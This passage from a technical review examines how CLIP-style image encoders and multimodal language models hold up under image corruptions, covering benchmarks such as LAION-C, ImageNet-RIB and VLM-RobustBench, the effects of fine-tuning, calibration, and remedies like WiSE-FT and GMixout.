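The second term is the same for every image. As $\alpha$ gets smaller, this term dominates, and the classifier increasingly favours class names that lie near $m$. For example, if the clean margin is 0.04 and the common point has a margin of −0.02, the prediction switches from $a$ to $b$ once $\alpha$ falls below one third.

In this model, the errors come from comparing image vectors that have moved with text vectors that have not. The classes keep their relative positions, so a new classifier fitted to the corrupted vectors could still separate the classes. Real corruption also destroys information, which no new classifier can restore. Still, the model suggests that zero-shot accuracy may understate how much information remains in the encoder's output, and a language model attached to the encoder might use some of it.

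### Architecture and training data across 84 encoders

RoZ covers six CLIP encoders, all from OpenAI. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) evaluates 84 zero-shot encoders and 127 ImageNet models trained without captions. Many of the zero-shot encoders were trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web.

Tu and colleagues used six types of corruption from 3D Common Corruptions, a benchmark that accounts for scene geometry. Fog, for instance, thickens with distance from the camera. The other types are flash, two kinds of motion blur, and wrong focus on near or far parts of the scene. These corruptions are closer to what a camera produces than those in ImageNet-C, which ignores depth.

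Tu and colleagues plotted accuracy on the corrupted images against clean accuracy, using only LAION-trained encoders, and fitted separate lines for convolutional encoders and Vision Transformers. The convolutional line was steeper for every corruption, and the difference in slope grew with severity. They conclude that convolutional encoders are more robust, but the slopes alone don't establish this. A steeper line means that corrupted accuracy rises faster with clean accuracy, but which group does better at a given clean accuracy also depends on how high each line is.

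Their results allow one direct comparison, between ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, because both were trained on the two-billion-pair version of LAION. Both average 64% on clean ImageNet and natural shifts. At the highest severity of the 3D corruptions, ConvNeXt-Base scores 35% and ViT-B/16 scores 34%. In RoZ, by contrast, transformers do better than ResNets. The two studies use different corruptions and different generations of convolutional network, so neither supports a general rule about which architecture is more robust.

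Training data had a larger effect. The table shows the average accuracy that Tu and colleagues measured on the 3D corruptions at the highest severity. MetaCLIP and DFN are web datasets whose makers filtered or rebalanced the image-text pairs to improve quality.

| Training data | Curated by its makers, per Tu and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | no | 32% | 38% |
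| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | yes | 35% | 45% |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | no | 34% | 42% |
| DFN, 2 billion pairs | yes | 40% | 50% |

The curated set of 400 million pairs gives better results than an uncurated set five times its size. Curation also raises accuracy on clean and naturally shifted images, by 6 points for ViT-B/16 in both comparisons. Much of the gain on corrupted images therefore probably reflects a better encoder overall. Tu and colleagues don't separate this general improvement from any gain specific to corruption robustness.

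Another test measures whether encoders rely on shape or texture, using images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. CLIP encoders favour shape more than the other models do. RoZ offers little evidence that this protects them from noise and blur, even though these damage fine texture first. CLIP ViT-B/32 makes 57.5% of its correct decisions by shape and CLIP ViT-B/16 only 47.3%, yet their retention on ImageNet-C is almost identical.

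A wrong label does less harm if the model's confidence drops along with its accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Tu and colleagues report that the calibration of CLIP encoders depends on their training data, although an earlier study had found the encoders well calibrated. Encoders trained on OpenAI's private data were well calibrated, while those trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models.

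Temperature scaling removed much of the problem. This method divides all of a model's class scores by a single constant, chosen on held-out clean images, before converting them into probabilities. For ViT-B/16 trained on either of the two LAION versions in the table, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 13 to 5 percentage points. After scaling, zero-shot CLIP encoders were better calibrated than the other models, even on shifted images, which were not used to choose the constant. All the shifts in this experiment were natural, so it provides no direct evidence about confidence on noisy or blurred images.

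### Familiar images as an explanation

Training on captions appears to help CLIP with sketches but not with noise. The leading explanation is that the gain does not come from the captions themselves. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts: the size of the training set, its diversity, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive training objective. They also collected the original Flickr text for a portion of ImageNet's photographs to compare training on the same pictures with captions and with labels. They found that diversity was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing.

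This fits RoZ's results on artwork. The web has many paintings and sketches of dogs, usually with the word "dog" nearby, but few photographs of dogs that software has repainted with the texture of a Van Gogh. CLIP does well on the paintings and sketches and badly on the repainted photographs. However, Fang and colleagues' experiments concern natural shifts, so applying their conclusion to corruption is an inference.

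Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contained images very similar to those in the natural-shift tests. OpenAI hasn't released the data, so the researchers used YFCC100M, a public Flickr collection that overlaps with it. They used CLIP's ResNet50x16 encoder to find test images whose vectors were very close to those of training images, removed those test images, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. They conclude that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

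The test is suggestive but weak. ImageNetV2's photographs also come from Flickr, which makes overlap with a Flickr collection more likely there than for the other shifts. ImageNetV2 is the only natural shift on which every CLIP encoder scored below its supervised counterpart, so overlap there can't explain CLIP's large lead on renditions. A photograph with many near-copies on the web also probably shows a common subject in a common pose, so removing such images would make the test harder for any model. Running the same reduced test on a supervised encoder would show how much of the fall comes from this added difficulty.

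Tu and colleagues, by contrast, consider overlap unlikely to have much effect on their findings. They note that OpenAI and the makers of LAION both found only isolated cases in which overlap changed a result. The disagreement is partly about what counts as overlap. Those checks look for copies of test images, but an encoder trained on thousands of sketches of dogs has an advantage on a new one even if none of them is a copy of it.

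To control for this broader kind of familiarity, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) built subsets of LAION that share no styles with particular test sets. One subset contains natural images and another contains renditions, so researchers can train an encoder on one and test it on the other. A subset without blurred, noisy or heavily compressed pictures would allow the same experiment for corruption, but it would be harder to build because a large share of ordinary web photographs are mildly compressed or blurred.

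### LAION-C and unfamiliar corruptions

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does poorly on images with synthetic shifts because its training data lacks them. Li, Klein and colleagues, by contrast, think the web contains so many noisy, blurred and compressed images that ImageNet-C no longer tests an encoder on anything unfamiliar.

The LAION-C paper gives three pieces of evidence. A search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related concepts easily turned up similar-looking images. Recent models also score high on ImageNet-C, with average accuracy near or above 60%. Finally, the distance from LAION's images in the feature space of a CLIP encoder, measured with a standard statistic called FID, was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, the paper's own benchmark.

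LAION-C applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs, at five intensities:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws it as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.
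- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Models choose among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat or chair, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. In a laboratory, 19 people did the same task after seeing each image for 2.5 seconds. All the caption-trained encoders in this study had further training on ImageNet, so their scores are not zero-shot results. This further training can itself reduce robustness.

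| Model or observer | Initial training | Clean ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | masked images | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | captions | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| ViT-H/14 (LAION) | captions | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| BEiT-v2 large | masked images | 87.4% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k labels | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B/32 (LAION) | captions | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| Best human observer | – | – | 55.2% |
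| Average human observer | – | – | 47.0% |

The models' clean accuracy, measured here on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, varies by less than 5 points, while their LAION-C scores vary by 31 points. Caption training gives no consistent advantage. The label-trained ViT-B/16 and the caption-trained ViT-B/32 have almost equal clean accuracy, but the ViT-B/16 scores nearly 11 points higher on LAION-C. Its smaller patches may have helped.

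EVA learned by filling in missing parts of images, and Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that this training may help models recognize partly covered objects. The large version of BEiT-v2, which also learned from masked images, scores 43.8% with stickers, nearly twice as much as OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but only 11.8% with geometric shapes, where OpenAI's encoder reaches 55.4%. Both distortions cover most of the object, so training on masked images can't fully explain how well a model handles them.

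Several models beat the best human observer overall, which Li, Klein and colleagues see as a sign of real progress on unexpected images. They also found that models and people make mistakes on different images. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still identify it, probably from the visible bits of background. A model that recognises a boat from the surrounding water may fail when the boat is on a trailer.

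The case against ImageNet-C is plausible but incomplete. Li, Klein and colleagues treat lower accuracy on LAION-C as evidence that its images are less familiar. But they set the intensities so that people or a ViT-B would be guessing at the top level, which makes the benchmark hard whether or not a model has seen such images. FID has a related weakness, since heavier damage can move images further from ordinary photographs even if the type of damage is common. Finding blurred images in LAION doesn't show how many there are or how much an encoder learned from them.

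However, familiarity with a distortion can greatly improve accuracy. Further training on images with LAION-C's distortions raised the ViT-H/14's accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

ImageNet-C still ranks models usefully. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, its ranking correlated with LAION-C's at a Kendall's tau of 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks order about 83% of model pairs the same way. ImageNet-C may be the better guide for someone choosing an encoder for blurred phone photographs, because that user needs an encoder that handles blur well, whether or not it learned to do so from the web.

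### Newer encoders

Google's SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, learns to judge separately whether each image-text pair matches, whereas CLIP learns to pick the right caption from a batch. In Tu and colleagues' tests on 3D corruptions, SigLIP ViT-B/16 averages 38% and CLIP ViT-B/16 averages 34%. The large versions of both average 46%, even though SigLIP's is 3 points better at ordinary classification. ViTamin-L, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, reaches 53%. These encoders also differ in training data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of SigLIP's objective or ViTamin-L's architecture.

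*DINOv3* (2025) compares its self-supervised encoder, which learned from images without captions or labels, with SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, two of the strongest recent encoders trained on image-text pairs. The researchers trained classifiers for the encoders on ImageNet and then applied them to other test sets. This removes the handicap of working from class names, but the results are not zero-shot.

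DINOv3 had the best results on ImageNet-C. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the two hardest natural shifts in the comparison, the Perception Encoder was slightly ahead of DINOv3, and SigLIP 2 was behind both. An encoder can evidently become very robust to corruption without captions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions. The largest DINOv3 model has about seven billion parameters, compared with about one billion for the largest SigLIP 2 encoder. DINO-family encoders also learn by matching differently cropped, recoloured and blurred views of the same image, so their training includes at least one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

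## What fine-tuning does to an encoder's robustness

Developers often fine-tune an existing encoder, training it further on a smaller set of labelled images, because this usually raises accuracy on the images they care about. It can raise or lower accuracy on corrupted images. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024, last revised October 2026), Hwang, Cheung and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 at three stages. As a zero-shot classifier, it scored 38.2% on ImageNet-C. A version trained further on ImageNet's labelled photographs scored 62.6%. The researchers then fine-tuned that version on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 classes, and its ImageNet-C accuracy fell to 7.2%.

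### Why the damage spreads beyond the new dataset

A zero-shot classifier chooses between two class names by the sign of the margin $v \cdot (t_a - t_b)$. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, which moves the vector $v$ of an image $x$ by some amount $d(x)$. If the text vectors $t_a$ and $t_b$ stay where they were, the margin changes by

$$d(x) \cdot (t_a - t_b).$$

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's image vectors in ways that help with the images and classes in the new dataset. The training objective doesn't control how the vectors change for other images, such as a noisy photo of a dog when the dataset contains only cars. The same weights process every image, so the dog photo's vector also changes and may end up closer to the vector for the wrong class name.

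The image vectors may have lost information, or they may only no longer match the text vectors. Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that performance can collapse without such a mismatch. Their main experiments use a classification layer trained on ImageNet labels, so no text vectors are involved. With this layer, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 loses an average of 38.0 points on other datasets, compared with 31.2 points as a zero-shot classifier. The loss is only 2.0 points with linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only the classification layer, so most of the damage comes from changes inside the encoder.

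To find where these changes occur, Hwang and colleagues compared each model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning. Deeper layers changed more in every model, but the CLIP models also changed a lot in early layers, especially in one component of the sixth layer. Freezing that component did not help, and the average loss for the LAION-2B model, whose encoder was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points. The large change in that component was evidently a symptom of the robustness loss, whose cause is still unknown.

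### The ImageNet-RIB benchmark

Hwang and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants of ImageNet. Four are natural shifts that appeared earlier (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet), and the others are ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-C, and two sets of photographs that software has turned into cartoons or drawings. The researchers fine-tune a model on one variant, test it on the other seven, and repeat the process until each variant has served once as the training set. If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is a model's original accuracy on variant $j$, and $A_i^{(j)}$ its accuracy there after fine-tuning on variant $i$, the robustness improvement is

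$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \left( A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)} \right),$$

with $n = 8$. This is Taori and colleagues' relative robustness, averaged over the test sets. The mean over all eight choices of training set is called mRI. ImageNet-C makes up only an eighth of it, so a model's mRI says fairly little about corruption by itself.

The table compares ViT-B/16 models that differ in their initial training. All were then trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs before the benchmark. AugReg is a training recipe with strong data augmentation. The middle columns come from a separate experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned each model on the ImageNet validation photographs.

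| Initial training | ImageNet-C before | ImageNet-C after validation photographs | mRI, eight variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | 56.0% | 59.5% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K | 58.3% | 59.8% | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 66.5% | 69.7% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI image-text pairs | 62.6% | 45.7% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B image-text pairs | 63.0% | 41.8% | −38.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model had the highest average accuracy over the eight variants, 61.5%, and the ImageNet-1K model had the lowest, 42.7%. Afterwards the order reversed, with 23.4% for LAION-2B and 44.0% for ImageNet-1K. Repeating the fine-tuning with three random seeds barely changed the results. On ImageNet-C alone, the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg started 3.5 points ahead of LAION-2B. Hwang and colleagues attribute this lead to the training recipe, whose augmentations include brightness and contrast changes like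 those in the test.

The experiment with validation photographs gives the clearest evidence about corruption. ImageNet-C consists of damaged copies of these photographs, so each model trained on the clean, labeled version of every test image. The OpenAI model correctly labeled 99.9% of the clean photographs after fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the damaged copies fell by almost 17 points, and its retention dropped from 73% to 46%. In contrast, the three supervised models in the table became more accurate on the damaged copies.

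This overlap also affects the main benchmark, ImageNet-C. The cartoon and drawing sets come from the same validation photographs, so a model fine-tuned on either set has already been trained on the scenes in ImageNet-C. It probably scores higher there than it would on unfamiliar photographs.

Results for single corruption types show that it matters which images a model is trained on, as well as how many. The next table covers three supervised ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on the drawings. ImageNet-21K-P is a processed version of ImageNet-21K.

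| Initial training | Frost | Zoom blur | All 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | 54% → 59% | 52% → 44% | 58.3% → 55.3% |
| ImageNet-21K-P | 55% → 61% | 53% → 46% | 61.4% → 57.9% |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 62% → 65% | 59% → 45% | 66.5% → 59.9% |

All three models got better at handling frost and worse at handling zoom blur. Perhaps pencil strokes have something in common with ice crystals on a window, while training on drawings with sharp lines doesn't prepare a model for blur. An average over 15 corruptions can hide a gain on one of them, such as frost.

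Fine-tuning more typically specialises an encoder in one subject. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned zero-shot ViT-B/32 encoders on Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, then tested them on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Image-text pairs in pretraining | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 100 million | 53% → 44% | 27% → 21% |
| LAION, 400 million | 60% → 14% | 35% → 6% |
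| OpenAI, 400 million | 60% → 6% | 36% → 3% |
| LAION, 2 billion | 67% → 7% | 42% → 3% |

The three encoders pretrained on 400 million pairs or more lost most of their ability to recognize ordinary objects, in both clean and corrupted images. The one pretrained on 100 million pairs lost much less. Because the losses also occurred on clean images, describing them as a new sensitivity to noise or blur would be misleading. The experiment also doesn't include blurred photographs of cars, which would matter more to someone who wants a car classifier.

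Pretraining data size can't fully explain the loss, though the table seems to show that more data leads to a larger loss. On ImageNet-RIB, a zero-shot ConvNeXt encoder pretrained on LAION-2B lost 16.9 points on average, while a zero-shot ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same data lost 37.4. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION's 400 million pairs lost 32.5, so architecture made more difference here than the fivefold change in data.

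### Training settings and small datasets

How fast the weights change matters a great deal. The main experiments use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, with a learning rate, which sets the size of each step, of 0.001. Hwang and colleagues chose this value because it is standard for ImageNet classifiers, but people who fine-tune CLIP usually use the AdamW optimiser with a rate near 0.00001. AdamW rescales the step for each weight, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

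With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model's average loss shrinks from 38.1 points to 4.8. Zero-shot CLIP encoders lose 0.9 to 2.6 points and still reach 99.6% accuracy on the fine-tuning images. At 0.001, AdamW does even more harm than SGD, and the CLIP models also fail to learn the new dataset properly. Lowering the SGD learning rate makes the LAION-2B model forget more slowly, but by the time it has learned the new images, its loss is still well above that of the ImageNet-21K model.

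Hwang and colleagues point out that the OpenAI and LAION-2B models still lose the most accuracy under the gentle AdamW setting. But LAION-2B still ends at an average of 56.7%, more than 10 points ahead of the ImageNet-1K model, which starts at 42.7% and changes by less than three points. The claim that a model with more pretraining data can end up less robust than one with less therefore holds for their SGD setting, and is mostly an argument against that setting. The AdamW results are averages over the benchmark, with no separate score for ImageNet-C, so it is unclear how much of the 62.6% a more careful version of the sketch experiment would preserve.

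Fine-tuning harms an encoder more when the dataset is small. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B encoder on a few photographs per ImageNet class, its accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, then recovered as they added photographs. Changing the learning rate and training length did not eliminate the drop. The supervised ImageNet-21K model lost much less accuracy, and the ImageNet-1K model improved.

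Fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't have to cause a collapse, though. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on 16 photographs per ImageNet class. Their method, GMixout, updated about 1% of the weights at a time in this test. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.4% on ImageNet, and from 59.1% to 60.3% on average across four natural shifts. They didn't repeat the test with corrupted images.

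### Remedies that keep the encoder close to the original

The simplest remedy is linear probing, which keeps the encoder frozen. After linear probing on ImageNetV2, the OpenAI model still scores 61.6% on ImageNet-C, compared with 25.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. But a frozen encoder can't adapt to unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues got 74.1% clean accuracy from linear probing and 89.7% from full fine-tuning.

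WiSE-FT tries to get some of both. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and then average its weights with the original ones:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned weights and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ if nothing is known about the task. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than the original.

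Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works because the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Averaging two unrelated networks normally gives a model that performs badly. If the two models are close enough, the output changes roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the unwanted change on unfamiliar images. Many images from the new dataset will still get the right label, because ordinary fine-tuning often pushes their scores well past the point where the prediction changes.

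On five natural shifts, WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier methods, and it raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 points. Wortsman and colleagues concentrate on natural shifts because they consider them more representative of the real world. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments on corruption, ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-Sketch lowers the OpenAI model's ImageNet-C accuracy from 62.6% to 7.2%. WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 0.5$ recovers part of the loss, reaching 25.5%.

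A smaller share of the fine-tuned weights helps more. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the OpenAI model's average loss over the whole benchmark falls from 18.1 points to 1.6. (Hwang and colleagues define $\alpha$ as the share of the original weights, so they call this setting 0.9.) They chose the value using the test results, which a developer can't do, and such a mixture probably loses much of what the model learned from the new images.

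LP-FT first trains a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, then fine-tunes the whole model. It is meant to avoid the misleading updates that a poor initial classifier causes in the encoder during ordinary fine-tuning. In the sketch experiment it barely helped, with 7.3% on ImageNet-C against 7.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The models in that experiment already had a good ImageNet classifier, so the first stage may have had little to fix. The result is therefore weaker evidence against LP-FT for a new task whose classifier starts from scratch.

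FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") addresses the link between images and text by turning each label into a caption and continuing CLIP's contrastive training on the new image-caption pairs. This should help a great deal if a broken link is the main problem. In Hwang and colleagues' tests with zero-shot ViT-B/16 encoders, FLYP reduced the average loss from 31.2 to 30.9 points for OpenAI's encoder and from 37.4 to 36.6 for LAION-2B. The improvement was larger for LAION-400M, from 32.5 to 26.0. These averages mostly cover natural shifts and restyled pictures, and they come from the harsh SGD setting.

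### Model soups, GMixout and CIFAR100-C

A model soup is an average of the weights of several fine-tuned models. Averaging partly cancels the errors of the individual models, provided that the models are similar enough. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tune a CLIP encoder five times for their soup. Hwang and colleagues instead average the original model, an ordinary fine-tuned one, one fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to important weights, and one fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to the original outputs. For the OpenAI model, their soup loses 16.0 points on average, while the model trained with the penalty on important weights loses 12.7 by itself. For CLIP models, a soup can therefore be worse than the best model in it.

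GMixout aims to get the benefit of a soup from one training run:

1. Choose a random tenth of the weights to train, and hold the rest at reference values called the anchor.
2. Train the chosen weights for a fixed number of steps, for example 100.
3. Move the anchor halfway towards the newly trained weights.
4. Choose another random set and repeat.

An older method, Mixout, chooses a new set of weights to train at every step and always resets the others to their pretrained values. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues argue that this makes the successive networks too similar for averaging to help much, and that the pretrained values are a poor reference point if the new task is very different from pretraining. In their test, GMixout used 2.6 GB of memory against 3.2 GB for full fine-tuning, but each step took 123 milliseconds instead of 70.

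They tested all these methods at only the highest severity of CIFAR100-C, which applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-100. Retention is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 64.3% | 33.3% | 52% |
| Linear probing | 74.1% | 42.9% | 58% |
| LP-FT | 74.6% | 43.0% | 58% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.7% | 57.6% | 64% |
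| Mixout | 88.7% | 55.7% | 63% |
| GMixout | 90.9% | 62.1% | 68% |
| Model soup | 91.1% | 63.0% | 69% |

Full fine-tuning, which did much harm in ImageNet-RIB, raises accuracy on corrupted images by 24 points here. The corrupted test images show the same 100 classes as the training images, and zero-shot CLIP had much room to improve because it performs poorly on such small images. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also used AdamW and tuned the learning rate for each method. For a developer whose corrupted images will resemble the fine-tuning data, this test is more relevant than the one with sketches.

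The soup is 0.9 points ahead of GMixout on corrupted images but takes five training runs. Both beat full fine-tuning by about 5 points. LP-FT's clean accuracy is only half a point above linear probing, which suggests that its second stage barely changed the encoder. GMixout has no published results on ImageNet-C, since its ImageNet tests cover only natural shifts.

The fine-tuning setting that works best on other kinds of shift may not be best for corrupted images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted how strongly fine-tuned CLIP models favour simple patterns. For all three architectures, the best strength was lower for nine CIFAR-10 corruptions than for a separate benchmark of shifted images.

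GMixout masks weights, while masked-image fine-tuning hides parts of the training images so that a model can't depend on one region of an object. Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Aminbeidokhti and colleagues include masked-image fine-tuning in their comparisons. Developers can also fine-tune directly on corrupted images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) did this with JPEG compression, and CLIP ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy on clean images barely changed.

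### Confidence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident as well as less accurate. The usual training loss keeps falling as the score of the correct class rises, even after the model has the right answer. A model with 99.9% accuracy on its training images has therefore learned to be nearly certain about almost every image it sees. If it stays this confident on noisy images, it will give wrong answers with high confidence. ImageNet-RIB and the CIFAR100-C test measure only accuracy, so how often this happens with the methods above is unknown.

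One kind of miscalibration also causes errors. Hwang and colleagues cite a study by Mai and colleagues of models fine-tuned on only some of their classes. Accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell mainly because the models scored them too low relative to the other classes. Correcting the scores afterwards recovered much of the lost accuracy. Temperature scaling can't recover it because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

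This could account for some of the loss after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, which contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It can't explain the loss after fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-Sketch, which contain all 1,000. Fine-tuning on these two datasets still reduced the OpenAI model's ImageNet-C accuracy to 25.7% and 7.2%, respectively.

CaRot trains for robustness and calibration together, but it requires fine-tuning both the image and text encoders in full. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' tests on DomainNet, which covers photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art, it averaged 71.3% on styles absent from fine-tuning, compared with 70.1% for zero-shot CLIP and 61.5% for full fine-tuning. They left it out of their CIFAR100-C comparison, so they did not measure how it affects confidence on noisy or blurred images.

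## How multimodal language models score on corrupted images

Image corruptions lower the scores of recent open multimodal models by only two to four percentage points on average, but a few lower them by 25 points or more. These figures come from VLM-RobustBench, in which Saxena and colleagues corrupted the images of MMBench, a general multiple-choice test. Earlier benchmarks used other tasks and scoring methods, and their results differ on which corruptions do the most harm.

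### Benchmarks from 2023 to 2025

One of the earliest tests, *ChEF* (2023), applied several corruptions of random severity to each image and also corrupted the text of the question. It then measured how much of a model's accuracy above random guessing remained. Because the corruptions were applied together, this score can't show which of them lowered the accuracy.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, introduced MMCBench, which asks models to describe images under 29 separate corruptions. It needs no reference answers. A CLIP encoder compares the original image $x_i$ with the caption that the model $f$ writes for the corrupted copy $c(x_i)$, and the score is

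$$100 \sum_{c=1}^{29} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(v(x_i),\, t(f(c(x_i)))\big),$$

where $v$ and $t$ give the vectors of an image and a text. The maximum is 2,900, but the best of 39 models, CogVLM, averaged only 857. That is a similarity of about 0.30 per corruption, and CLIP rarely gives much more than this to an accurate caption of a clean photograph.

On randomly chosen images, CogVLM's score fell by 5% between light and heavy corruption, from 886 to 841, and Qwen-VL-Chat's fell by 13%, from 844 to 738. The results include no score for clean images, so the full loss is unknown. Models built on large language models scored higher than older captioning systems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to greater resilience, but the newer models may simply write better captions. The scoring also penalises caution, so MiniGPT-v2 came last because it tended not to describe corrupted images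 at all.

In *R-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 33 corruptions from seven stages of an image's path to the model, from the scene and the camera through encoding and transmission to later enhancement. For the scene and camera stages, they took a clean photograph, changed the conditions and photographed the subject again. They produced the other corruptions with software. The benchmark has 1,485 questions, divided equally among multiple choice, open questions and captions.

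For a correct answer $y$, a clean image $x$ and its corrupted version $x'$, R-Bench averages two scores:

$$R_a = S(y, f(x')), \qquad R_r = S(y, f(x)) \cdot S(f(x), f(x')),$$

where $S$ is the similarity of two answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues call $R_r$ relative robustness, although it differs from Taori and colleagues' measure of that name. Suppose the correct answer is "clear", and a model answers "sunny" for the clean image and "rainy" for the corrupted one. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.4, $R_r$ is 0.32. The first factor stops a model from earning a high score by repeating the same mistake, but it also favours models that are accurate on clean images, whether or not corruption affects them less.

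GPT-4o ranked first among the 20 models tested on R-Bench, which pairs every corrupted image with a clean one. The benchmark is still in use, but later papers often report results only for the corrupted images. Hao and colleagues criticize R-Bench for lacking clean counterparts, a criticism that fits this later practice better than the original design.

*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 on two question-answering benchmarks, using 19 image corruptions at five severities. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, defocus blur and snow did the most damage. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, frost and impulse noise were worst, while motion blur and brightness had little effect. Usama and colleagues attribute the pattern to transformers relying more on coarse structure than on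 fine detail. They tested only one model, so they could not compare architectures, and that model's small fixed input size had already shrunk the text in the images.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) presents MLLM-IC, a benchmark that covers 40 corruption types and 34 abilities. The table shows results on its smaller version, which has 50 questions per ability. Retention is calculated from the published accuracies.

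| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Retention | Blur only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 73.2% | 92% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.7% | 71.9% | 91% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 73.1% | 67.2% | 92% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 62.2% | 88% | 53.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.6% | 62.7% | 94% | 58.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 28.3% | 102% | 27.2% |

GPT-4o is more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on clean images but less accurate on blurred ones. The scores don't separate GPT-4o's wrong answers from questions it declined to answer. MiniGPT-4 is another model that keeps its accuracy on corrupted images (102% of its clean-image accuracy) but is only slightly more accurate than guessing.

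### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues test models on 49 types of corruption, 42 of which they apply at three severities. The other seven, such as flips and conversion to greyscale, have no severity levels, so there are 133 settings in total. The questions come from MMBench and from MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten options each. The March 2026 preprint covers 11 open models from four families. The ICML 2026 version covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and has the same headline figures. The detailed results below come from the preprint and, unless stated otherwise, cover the nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

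At low severity, MMBench scores fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption. At high severity, they fell by more than ten points in 38 combinations. The table gives the average drop in points for two families.

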